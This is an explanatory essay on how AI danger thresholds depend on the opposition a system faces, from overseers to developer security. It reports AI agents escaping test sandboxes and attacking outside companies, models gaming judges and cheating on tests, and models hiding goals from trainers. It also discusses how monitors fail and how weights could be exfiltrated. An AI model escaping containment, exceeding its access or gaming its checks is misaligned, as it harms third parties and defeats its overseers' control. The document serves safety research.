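# Dangerous compared with what? How the choice of comparison sets the danger threshold for an advanced AI system

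## Why a danger threshold depends on what the system is up against

A danger threshold for an advanced AI system is the point at which the system could cause a stated catastrophe if it tried, given the opposition it would meet. Lawmakers, AI companies and researchers use various thresholds to decide when a developer should run extra tests, tighten its security or hold off on training a stronger model. A danger threshold depends on the opposition as well as the system, though these groups often treat it as a property of the system alone. Similarly, a burglar who can open every lock in a village may get nowhere at a bank, so nobody can say how dangerous the burglar is without knowing which building the burglar is targeting. For an AI system, the building corresponds to a comparison class, which is the set of people, systems and defenses against which someone measures what the system can do.

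Suppose a company has trained a model to carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and runs several thousand copies of it to write software. If the model set out to do harm, could it fool the people and AI models that check its code? Could it get past the company's security and run on computers elsewhere? Could it beat other AI systems of about its own strength? Could it defeat a whole society that uses AI itself, has armies, and can cut the power?

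A yes to one of these questions doesn't mean a yes to the rest. If the checkers are a few overworked engineers and a cheap model that looks at one change in fifty, planting a flaw in the code may be easy. But the same company might use equipment that lets data out so slowly that copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would take months. If the model did escape, it could be the best hacker in the world or only the fifth best, and it would have no soldiers in either case. The questions also don't always get harder further down the list. A model that a government had put in control of its armed drones would threaten society without needing to escape.

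In a real incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past their checkers and out of their test environment but did rather little against the wider world. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit vulnerable software when they hacked the infrastructure around the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) summarizes a later investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) had worked together through a message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI missed several chances to notice, the earliest in late May. Booth calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences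 limited.

This doesn't prove that they would have failed at something bigger, since they weren't attempting it, but the gap looks large. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) draws on experience as a company commander responsible for roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. Steckler judges that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. This is one officer's view of one generation of equipment, and a more automated army might fare worse.

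### Absolute and relative thresholds

An absolute threshold is a fixed point on a scale that measures only the system itself. The most familiar such scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is practical because a developer can calculate it before training starts. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US export rules, set a threshold at 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes both thresholds.

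Compute is only a loose indicator of danger, and it has become less reliable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) already treated it as "an imperfect proxy for risk", partly because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. The research group Epoch AI writes in *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* that pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, once took 90 to 99% of the compute, and that more pretraining compute reliably produced a stronger model. Developers now also rely on methods such as distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and later training in reasoning, and current rules often don't count the compute these methods use.

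Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. McCandlish argued that a rule based only on that threshold could miss capable models, and that relying on it had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. The counts are this low even with the later training stages included, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

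A fixed threshold can also fail in the other direction, by covering many models. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. A model that barely exceeds it that year will exist alongside many others, including a good number that are stronger and some that are used for defense. A regulator can't learn about these other models from the compute of the one being assessed.

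Skills make better absolute thresholds than compute does, because they are closer to the harm. OpenAI's safety policy, for instance, rates the most dangerous level of hacking ability "critical". *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company announced it could no longer rule out that one of its models had reached that level. But even a hacking threshold is partly relative, because the number of systems a model can break into depends on how well people have defended them. A model that could break into most of the software of 2026 might find far fewer openings once other models had reviewed the same code.

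Some proposals fall between the two types. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems, so a model could become much more skilled without any change in its pretraining loss. Still, unlike a plain compute limit, Pachocki's scheme takes account of what the system is up against. Each limit is a fixed number, but a laboratory may cross it only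 when its ability to understand and monitor its models has reached a set milestone.

### The chance that an attempt succeeds

A relative threshold puts the opposition into the definition itself. Write *c* for the system's capability, *o* for the opposition it meets, and *P*(*c*, *o*) for the probability that an attempt at the stated catastrophe succeeds. The system crosses the threshold when

*P*(*c*, *o*) ≥ *p*

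where *p* is the chance of success at which people have decided to call a system dangerous. *P* rises with capability and falls with opposition, so growth in one can cancel growth in the other.

Chess ratings illustrate how a system's danger depends on the defenses it faces. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score depends only on the gap between the two players' ratings, and a player rated 400 points above the opponent has an expected score of about 91%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system rated 2,400 faces defenses rated 2,000, so its attempts succeed about 91% of the time. Two years later, a system rated 2,800 faces defenses rated 2,900, and its attempts succeed about 36% of the time. The later system is less dangerous by this measure, even though it is more capable in absolute terms, because the defenses improved more than the AI did. If the defenses had stayed at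 2,000, its attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time.

The opposition an AI system faces can grow or shrink. It grows when software makers use AI to find flaws before attackers do, or when last year's best model becomes cheap enough to use as a guard. A developer that has had one model escape will probably also watch its next model more closely. Opposition shrinks when a firm hands its accounts to AI agents and lets its bookkeepers go, because fewer people are left who would notice that the figures were wrong.

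The formula is a simplification, because neither capability nor opposition is really a single number. That is why the imagined company's model could have a high chance against its checkers and a negligible one against an army. The right value of *p* depends on the stakes, since a 1% chance that a model kills everyone calls for a stronger response than a 1% chance that it steals some passwords. It also matters how many attempts the system gets. A system with a 10% chance of success at each of ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would rarely be independent, since a failed one alerts the defenders and may also teach the attacker something.

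### Takeover and the first critical try

The catastrophe considered in most of this literature is takeover, the lasting disempowerment of humanity by one or more AI systems. An AI system has a decisive strategic advantage if its attempt at takeover would succeed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four types of this advantage, according to whether one system acts or several do (Carlsmith (2024), *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*). As long as AI systems could not succeed, people are safe from takeover whatever the systems want. The first critical try is the first time that AI systems could succeed if they tried, so that avoiding takeover depends on what they choose.

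The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting the development of superintelligent AI. In a 2022 passage that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky tied it to a "dangerous" level of intelligence and gave examples, such as a system smart enough to treat humans as manipulable machinery, or one that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacked. These examples implicitly involve the system's opposition, although they read like absolute thresholds because each starts from what the system is "smart enough" to do. The number of machines a system can hack, for instance, depends on who has secured them.

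Carlsmith points out that a "critical try" need not be alarming. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water makes a critical try at not swallowing poison, but the water is almost certainly fine. People have also got hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by learning enough from safer trials, though whether AI allows for that kind of learning is disputed. There may be no single moment when the first critical try occurs, because takeover succeeds with some probability. Carlsmith expects that there might be a succession of systems, each likelier to succeed than the last. In the notation above, a person who sets *p* at 10% will date the first critical try earlier than one who sets it at 90%. A system whose chance of success falls between the two might well attempt takeover, particularly if it expected a stronger successor with other goals to replace it.

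Carlsmith also concludes from the relative view that people should try to prevent any single AI system from ever getting a decisive strategic advantage. They could do this by keeping power widely distributed and continually improving defenses, so that the world stays strong relative to each system however capable the systems become. That aim would make no sense if the threshold were absolute, because capability would sooner or later cross any fixed line. But if one system could copy or improve itself fast enough, or started far enough ahead, the rest of the world might not have time to keep up.

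The threshold is central to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which divides the history of AI into Before and After. In the Before period, the AI is "not powerful enough to kill us all" and cannot "resist our attempts to change its goals" (p. 161). In the After period, it must never try to kill people, "because it would succeed".

The definition combines two comparisons. It measures the power to kill everyone against all that humanity can muster, but the ability to resist a change of goals against only the developer's staff and their tools. A system could have the second ability years before the first. A model that recognized when its trainers were testing it, and behaved as they wished while they watched, might keep its goals through every round of retraining and still be too weak to defeat a police force. Such a model fits neither Before nor After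 as the book defines them. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the difference in a parenthesis that mentions the power to resist being aligned "separately", but they then describe After only as the time when one superintelligence, or a set of them, could kill everyone. There is a case for grouping the two abilities, since each deprives people of a way to correct a mistake. But people lose less when they can't change a model's goals, because developers can still switch it off if they realize they need to.

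The supplement also contains an illustration that fits the relative view better than the absolute one. Suppose someone tests a co-worker, Bob, for the post of national dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. This is a poor test because the townspeople can still beat Bob up and refuse to hand over the job, whereas a real dictator commands an army. Bob could cross the danger threshold between the two posts without learning anything new, because he would no longer face effective opposition.

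### What a system could do and what it would do

All of these definitions include the words "if it tried" or something like them. This wording matters because a danger threshold concerns what a system can do, not whether it has any motive to do it. Steckler lists three conditions for a military takeover by AI: the AI would have to want it, it would have to be physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and humans would have to be careless enough to give it the power. Only the first is about motive. The third is about the opposition, which people can weaken by their own decisions.

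The Hugging Face incident shows that an AI agent can be capable of breaking out of a test environment without any evident wish to rule anybody. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity interviewed for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejected headlines that said the agent had gone rogue, saying that it had been given a task "and it did it", by cheating. The lack of an evident wish for power is only partly reassuring, because an agent that breaks into another company to get a test result can do serious damage without seeking power, and a more capable one could do more.

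A system that wanted to take over would have good reason to behave well until its chances were high, so good behavior below the danger threshold is weak evidence of how a system would behave above it. This problem hardly arises with individual people because, as Carlsmith observes, no human could take over today's world without the cooperation of other humans. Nobody's safety has had to depend on one person's good character alone. Developers rely on the same sort of protection when they argue that a present-day model is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and their argument depends on how accurately they have estimated the opposition it would face.

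The four comparison classes run from the nearest opposition to the widest. The first is a system's overseers, the people and AI models that directly check its outputs and actions. The second is its developer's security, which includes access limits, monitoring and protection of model weights. The third is rival AI systems of similar or slightly lower capability, whoever runs them. The fourth is AI-assisted capacity, which is what all of society, using the AI tools it has, could do against a hostile system.

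## Measured against the people and models that check its work

The narrowest comparison is between a system and its overseers. The system crosses this danger threshold when they can no longer tell its good work from its bad work. Their approval is useful only to the extent that they are more likely to approve good work than bad. Suppose that 5% of a coding model's changes contain a flaw, and that its overseers approve 90% of the sound changes and 30% of the flawed ones. Fewer than 2% of the approved changes then contain a flaw. If the overseers also approve 90% of the flawed changes, 5% of the approved changes contain a flaw, the same share as before review.

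Oversight works as a cycle. The system does some work, such as writing a program. An overseer, often a person with help from another model, checks the work and approves or rejects it, catching some errors and missing others. The developer may then use the verdict in training, which makes the system more likely to produce the kind of work the overseer approved. In that case, a missed error does harm twice, because the flawed work is released and the system learns that such flaws are rewarded.

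Outside training, the cycle ends with the verdict. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the usual overseer of a deployed model as one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy and often compare it with debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge.

### When checking is easier than producing

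A weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system only if checking work takes less ability than doing it, as is often the case. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, because producing an answer means searching a vast number of possibilities, while checking concerns only one candidate. Anyone with a reliable checker could in principle produce answers by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the two tasks differ by the work the search takes. The P versus NP question in computer science is whether that search can always be avoided. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this to the distinction in psychology between recalling something and recognizing it.

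Where an exact check exists, the gap in ability between a system and its checker hardly matters. A simple proof-checking program can verify a formal proof that no mathematician could have found. But no such program exists for a research plan or a legal brief. A verifier can then judge quality only approximately, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes, so using it to select work raises the average quality but does not guarantee that any given piece is right.

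Models tend to check work better than they produce it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to hard, open-ended math problems and then marked their own steps. Each judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had gotten right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found the same on programming and logic problems, where models that solved 60–74% of the problems judged 76–91% of answers correctly. These results are weaker than they look, because a model that approved everything would match the solve rate without checking at all, so only the margin above that rate is evidence of skill.

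The advantage of verifying over producing can also disappear. *The Future of Facts* discusses an evaluation that found no gap between the two on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models seemed better at producing. Long pieces of work by AI agents are hard to check too. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested AI judges on the work of research agents. The best judge reached 54.5% accuracy on errors in tool use and 47.5% on errors in the final reports. The judges were generally better at spotting badly formed tool calls than claims that the evidence didn't support.

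A better or better-informed judge doesn't necessarily solve this. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gave two AI judges the policy document the agents were supposed to follow. The weaker judge didn't change, while the stronger one became stricter but no more discriminating. In the notation above, *a* fell along with *b*.

### How the odds depend on the gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how large a gap in ability oversight can tolerate. They set language models against each other in four games. In each, one model, which they called Houdini, tried to defeat oversight, and another, the Guard, tried to stop it. They used up to 14 models, each of which played both roles against the others, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. The overseer's chance of winning follows the formula used in chess:

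*W* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

Here *D* is the system's rating in that game minus the overseer's. If the two are level, the overseer wins half the time. If the system is 400 points ahead, 10^(400/400) is 10, so the overseer wins one game in eleven, or about 9%. If the system is 800 points ahead, the overseer wins about 1% of games.

These ratings each apply to a single game, so the researchers measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model could play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again once there was nothing left to learn. A simple counting game with a known winning strategy showed this pattern. They then fitted lines to the results of the four oversight games and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400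 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | What greater general ability brings | Success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly hostile | Both sides improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | The system improves quickly, the overseer barely | 10.0% |
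| Wargames | Prevent an AI's escape in a simulated company | The overseer improves, the system doesn't | 9.4% |

The success rates assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the overseer would lead by 200 points in the game if the two sides were equal in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point to either side's game rating, and the target system is 500 points ahead in general ability. With a single check, the overseer is 300 points behind in the game and succeeds 15% of the time. With one intermediate model, the overseer in each of the two checks is 50 points behind, and both checks succeed 18% of the time. With two intermediate models, all three checks succeed only 16% of the time,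 because the extra step is one more chance to fail. Nesting therefore helps only slightly in this example. Engels and colleagues found that a single step was usually best in games that favor the system even at equal ability.

The slopes explain why the same general gap can matter so much more in one task than in another. For a single check, the gap in the game is

*D* = *s* + *m* × *G*

where *G* is the gap in general ability, *m* is the number of game points that the system gains for each point of general ability, and *s* is the lead it would have over an overseer of equal general ability. Take a general gap of 400 and a game that starts level, so that *s* is zero. If *m* is 0.1, the system leads by only 40 points and the overseer still wins 44% of the time. If *m* is 1, the overseer wins 9%. Debate resembles the first case, since abler debaters were no better at winning over the judge.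 Backdoor Code is closer to the second, although there the overseer started with an advantage.

The system's starting lead *s* also matters, which is why Wargames had the worst result of the four games despite having much the same slopes as Debate. Debate's 51.7% is less reassuring than it seems, because a judge who picked a side at random would get 50%, while a random player would almost never win the other three games.

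These are rough estimates from models that are now old. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, a spread of 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond any pair the researchers tested. The systems misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and the games were simpler than real work. The steep slope in Backdoor Code partly reflects competence, because more capable models more often produced a hidden flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no harder to spot. Even so, the dependence on the task matters because it means no single gap in general ability marks the point at which overseers lose. A model could be well past its overseers in one kind of work while they still check another kind reliably.

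Engels and colleagues point out that even if each attempt is likely to succeed, the overall chance of success keeps falling when developers have to repeat the whole process at regular intervals and any failure is permanent. If each round carries an independent 10% risk of failure, the chance of still being in control drops below half after the seventh round.

### Newer models and better-equipped judges

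More recent experiments have mostly tested whether debate can strengthen an overseer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. Combining several judges' votes in a weighted vote raised accuracy after a debate to 65.3%. This is progress, but guessing would have scored 50%, and the questions had known answers.

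AI judges gained less from debate than people did. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A company that uses cheaper models for checking can't assume a method that helps people will also help those models.

Elasky and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They gave a weaker AI judge an answer from a stronger model, together with a critique from a second copy of the stronger model. The critique helped in three of five pairings, including Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5. A judge can benefit even when it is far behind the system it checks. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, against 62.5% for the model it was judging. But the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers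 from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In one pairing where the critique didn't help, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. If the finding holds, though, the system is being measured against the judge and the best available critic together, and the judge's ability alone can be a poor guide to the danger threshold. The weakness is that the critic may side with the system. The best available critic will often be a copy of the system under review, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

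Developers may not be using these oversight protocols much yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using them in production. It also identifies no research on scaling human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments that automated AI research produces. An overseer who could judge any one piece of work correctly may still miss problems when there are ten thousand pieces to read.

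### What happens when training uses the verdict

The systems discussed so far weren't learning from the overseer's verdicts. A model trained to win approval gets better at winning it, whether or not its work improves. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this at Google DeepMind with math problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers, and the researchers used the answer key only for measurement. The trained model started slightly below its judge's level at solving the problems and soon overtook it. After that, its reward kept climbing while its accuracy fell. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the decline came sooner.

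Adding a critic to the training raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the gap. More importantly, accuracy then stayed high for much longer. But the critic needed constraints too. In early trials without a word limit, it learned to exploit the judge and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues caution that subjects without a clear right answer may be harder, because a judge has less to check a persuasive argument against.

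*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested much smaller models, and its results suggest that how badly a model fools its judge during training depends on the judge's own skill rather than on the gap between the two. In one test, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) went from accepting 45% of the wrong answers from a model a third of its size to accepting 99%, while the trained model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. A judge from the same family with 7 billion parameters went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to 47%, and the trained model's accuracy did not change.

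Wang also compared pairs of judges in which one had a larger lead over its model than the other. If the size of the lead were decisive, the judge with the larger lead should have held out at least as long. In one pair, chosen before the runs, training fooled that judge 3.5 times sooner than the other. The study had only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and in nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the model. Still, the finding complicates a purely relative threshold, because a judge with blind spots may fail against a weaker model that gets enough attempts to find them.

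### When AI systems supply the overseers

Once AI systems do much of the work of building and checking their successors, the strength of the overseers depends on how many of those systems cooperate. EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a mathematical model of this situation in 2026, built mainly by David Johnston. It divides the AI labor that goes into making new AI into two pools, cooperative and uncooperative. Cooperative labor tends to produce systems that are easier to oversee, while uncooperative labor tends to produce systems that are harder to oversee or correct, and both kinds of system tend to pass their trait on. The model counts labor task by task, so one AI system can contribute to both pools.

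The pools interact in a lopsided way. People and cooperative AI sometimes produce uncooperative systems by accident, which Johnston calls leakage, and nothing leaks back. Cooperative labor and people also build up monitoring, while uncooperative labor builds up ways to evade it. Evasion grows even when nobody works on it, because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch. The share of misbehavior that developers can see is monitoring divided by monitoring plus evasion, and they can fix only what they have seen. Leaving out some details, the production of new uncooperative labor is

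*N* = (1 − *f*) × (*l* × *C* + *r* × *U*)

where *f* is the share of misbehavior that developers have found and fixed, *l* is the leakage rate, *C* is human and cooperative labor, *U* is uncooperative labor, and *r* is how well uncooperative labor reproduces itself compared with cooperative labor.

The central estimates are about 28% for *f* today, 6.2% for *l* and 1 for *r*, with five times as much human labor as AI labor and 5% of the AI labor uncooperative. For every 100 units of AI labor there are 500 units of human labor, so the 595 cooperative units leak about 37 units, and the 5 uncooperative units reproduce themselves. Fixes remove 28% of these 42 units and leave 30, which is 5% of the 600-unit total, so the uncooperative share holds steady. Without the human labor, the 95 cooperative units leak about 6 units, the 5 uncooperative units again reproduce themselves, and about 8 of these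 11 units survive the fixes. The uncooperative share therefore starts to rise, from 5% to 8% of the 100 units. As it rises, more labor goes into evasion, and fixes catch less. On the central estimates, the share eventually settles at about 25%.

EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, and openly calls that line somewhat arbitrary. Several changes would bring the result below it:

- leakage at about half the central estimate
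- uncooperative labor that reproduces itself less than 70% as well as cooperative labor
- about three times as much monitoring
- fixing known problems about six times as fast.

Faster fixing helps only up to a point, because problems that monitoring has missed can't be fixed. Even extremely fast fixing leaves the share at about 8%. Small changes for the worse can turn the central case into a full takeover, according to EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, an illustrated summary of the model. When Johnston varied the uncertain parameters together, 35% of the simulated futures stayed below the 10% line.

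The 25% figure deserves little weight as a forecast. The starting share rests on observed misbehavior of about 2.5% and a guess that developers see half of what happens. The model also treats all present misbehavior as if it could propagate itself, which Johnston acknowledges is not true today. If only a tenth of it could, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5%. The model is more useful for showing that leakage and self-propagation matter most.

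The model also has no single moment of handover, even when AI labor overtakes human labor. On the central path, if AI labor keeps growing at its assumed rate, the uncooperative share crosses 10% roughly 1.4 years after that point and then keeps rising slowly. The change is gradual partly because the model holds its parameters constant. A sudden jump in leakage would cause an abrupt failure. But if the gradual path is about right, there will be no particular day on which the overseers lose.

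The overseers' records would not settle the question either. The chance of staying under the line rises from 35% to 60% if observed misbehavior is no higher than today's when AI labor equals human labor, and falls to 29% if it is higher. But for every good path in the simulations, there is a bad path whose rate of observed misbehavior stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely.

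### Beyond the overseers' reach

Once a system crosses this threshold, its overseers' approval no longer distinguishes sound work from flawed work, and training on their verdicts no longer reliably corrects faults they don't see. The system may still be doing excellent work for honest reasons, as a good surgeon does when the patient can't follow the operation, but the overseers can't tell from the work. They might recover some evidence later by testing an old model with newer methods. EleutherAI found signs in Anthropic's published evaluations that newer audits uncover more misbehavior in the same models, but overseers learn of that misbehavior only after the model has been in use.

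The system has defeated only the people and models that check its work. It hasn't copied its weights, outmatched any other AI system or taken control of anything outside its tasks. If a flawed program passes review, the developer can still limit and monitor what it reaches when it runs, without being able to judge the code.

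## Measured against the developer's security

A developer limits which files, accounts and networks a system can use, and monitoring alerts staff when the system does something odd. The developer also protects the model weights to stop anyone, including the system itself, from copying them to other machines. As long as every copy runs on computers the developer controls, staff can shut the system down.

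A system crosses this danger threshold when it could keep running against its developer's wishes. It might escape by copying its weights to computers elsewhere, or it might stay on the developer's computers and set up what METR calls a rogue deployment, "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The developer could still shut these agents down, but wouldn't know they were running.

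### Security levels for model weights

The usual scale for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND that is mainly about theft by people. It sets out five security levels, from SL1 to SL5. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, explains SL1, SL3 and SL5 plainly. The report also covers 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

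| Level | Attackers the defenses should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Skilled professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the developer is their top priority |

Because each level corresponds to a kind of attacker, the scale also gives a rough danger threshold for models. If a model hacks as well as a cybercrime syndicate, a developer at SL2 can't count on containing it, while a developer at SL4 probably can.

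A model isn't exactly comparable to a thief, because it is already inside the developer's systems, while a thief has to break in. It may run as thousands of copies and write some of the code that the developer's security depends on. This access makes it more like an employee than a thief, although it can't physically remove a hard drive.

Weight protection also depends on time. If the weights take up *W* gigabytes and *r* gigabytes a day can leave without setting off an alarm, copying them takes *W*/*r* days. If monitoring has a chance *d* of catching the copying on any given day, the chance that the copy finishes unnoticed is

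(1 − *d*)^(*W*/*r*)

Suppose 1,000 gigabytes must be copied out at 10 gigabytes a day, with a 2% chance of detection each day. The copying takes 100 days and has about a 13% chance of finishing unnoticed. At 100 gigabytes a day, it takes 10 days and the chance rises to 82%. Raising the daily chance of detection to 10% would lower that to 35%. A developer can therefore make up for a weak limit on outgoing data with better monitoring, up to a point. But the formula holds only if each day's check is independent, and a monitor that misses the copying one day for a systematic reason will probably miss it the next day too.

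The public record doesn't show which RAND level each developer meets. Anthropic holds its models to its own standard, ASL-3, which aims to protect the weights against most attackers but not the most capable states. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's February 2026 policy keeps ASL-3 protections for all its models and requires security against insiders. The policy also refers to SL4 and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary, notes that Anthropic cites RAND's view that strong protection against states is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies. Work on SL5 is at an early stage, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of the requirements.

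By Anthropic's account, a company alone could not reliably contain a model that could hack as well as the best state agencies.

### Tests of replication and rogue deployment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the skills a model would need to escape. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks in four areas: obtaining money and other resources, copying weights out, running copies on new computers, and keeping them running for long periods. When AISI tested five leading models in 2025, it found no credible threat of self-replication. The models could start copies on rented cloud computers and extract weights from behind simple defenses, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

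An escaping system needs all four skills, so its chance of success can be much lower than its score in any one area. If it had an independent 80% chance of passing each step, it would pass all four about 41% of the time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes later tests of the five best models from the third quarter of 2025, in which several of the skills improved, though only in controlled and simplified settings. These results are more than a year old, and they are better evidence about the skills than about the defenses a model would meet at a real company.

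METR came closer to testing the comparison itself. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR then considered whether the agents working inside these companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. This meant assessing which harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might try, and whether the attempt would get past the safeguards.

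METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them robust enough to withstand serious security and monitoring measures. By this assessment, a developer could plausibly no longer rule out a rogue deployment but could still end one without much difficulty. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

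This is better evidence than a benchmark score because it accounts for actual defenses, but it had limits as an audit. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its private information, and could redact or anonymize that information. METR decided which redactions were important enough to disclose, and acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgments.

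### Containment failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models defeated the company's containment for days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had regained unintended internet access by 8 July. The alarm that led OpenAI to discover the incident came 11 days later, on 19 July. The 10-day copy in the example above would have finished in that time. By 19 July the agents had attacked Hugging Face, and others had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

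The agents were mostly trying to cheat on a test. According to *'Warning shots' for AI*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, roughly a third of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents' training had taught them to persist. They weren't trying to escape permanently, but they were already skilled enough to defeat the containment OpenAI had in place for these tests.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. In 141,006 evaluation runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which models had intruded on real companies. That rate is low, at one incident for every 47,000 runs, but it would still give a developer about an 88% chance of at least one more in the next 100,000 runs. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access in its own cybersecurity tests and reported a much higher rate, with unsanctioned actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs.

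Anthropic's three incidents provide less evidence about the models' ability to escape than OpenAI's incident does. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a configuration error at an outside evaluator had left internet access open, so the models did not need to break out. They met almost no opposition. A company can protect its model weights very well and still run a test in a poorly secured environment, so an assessment based on its best defenses will set the danger threshold too high.

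Anthropic had been strengthening its defenses since April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But this work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. After the incidents, Anthropic added a real-time monitor to its own cybersecurity evaluations. The monitor blocks a suspected escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had also cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

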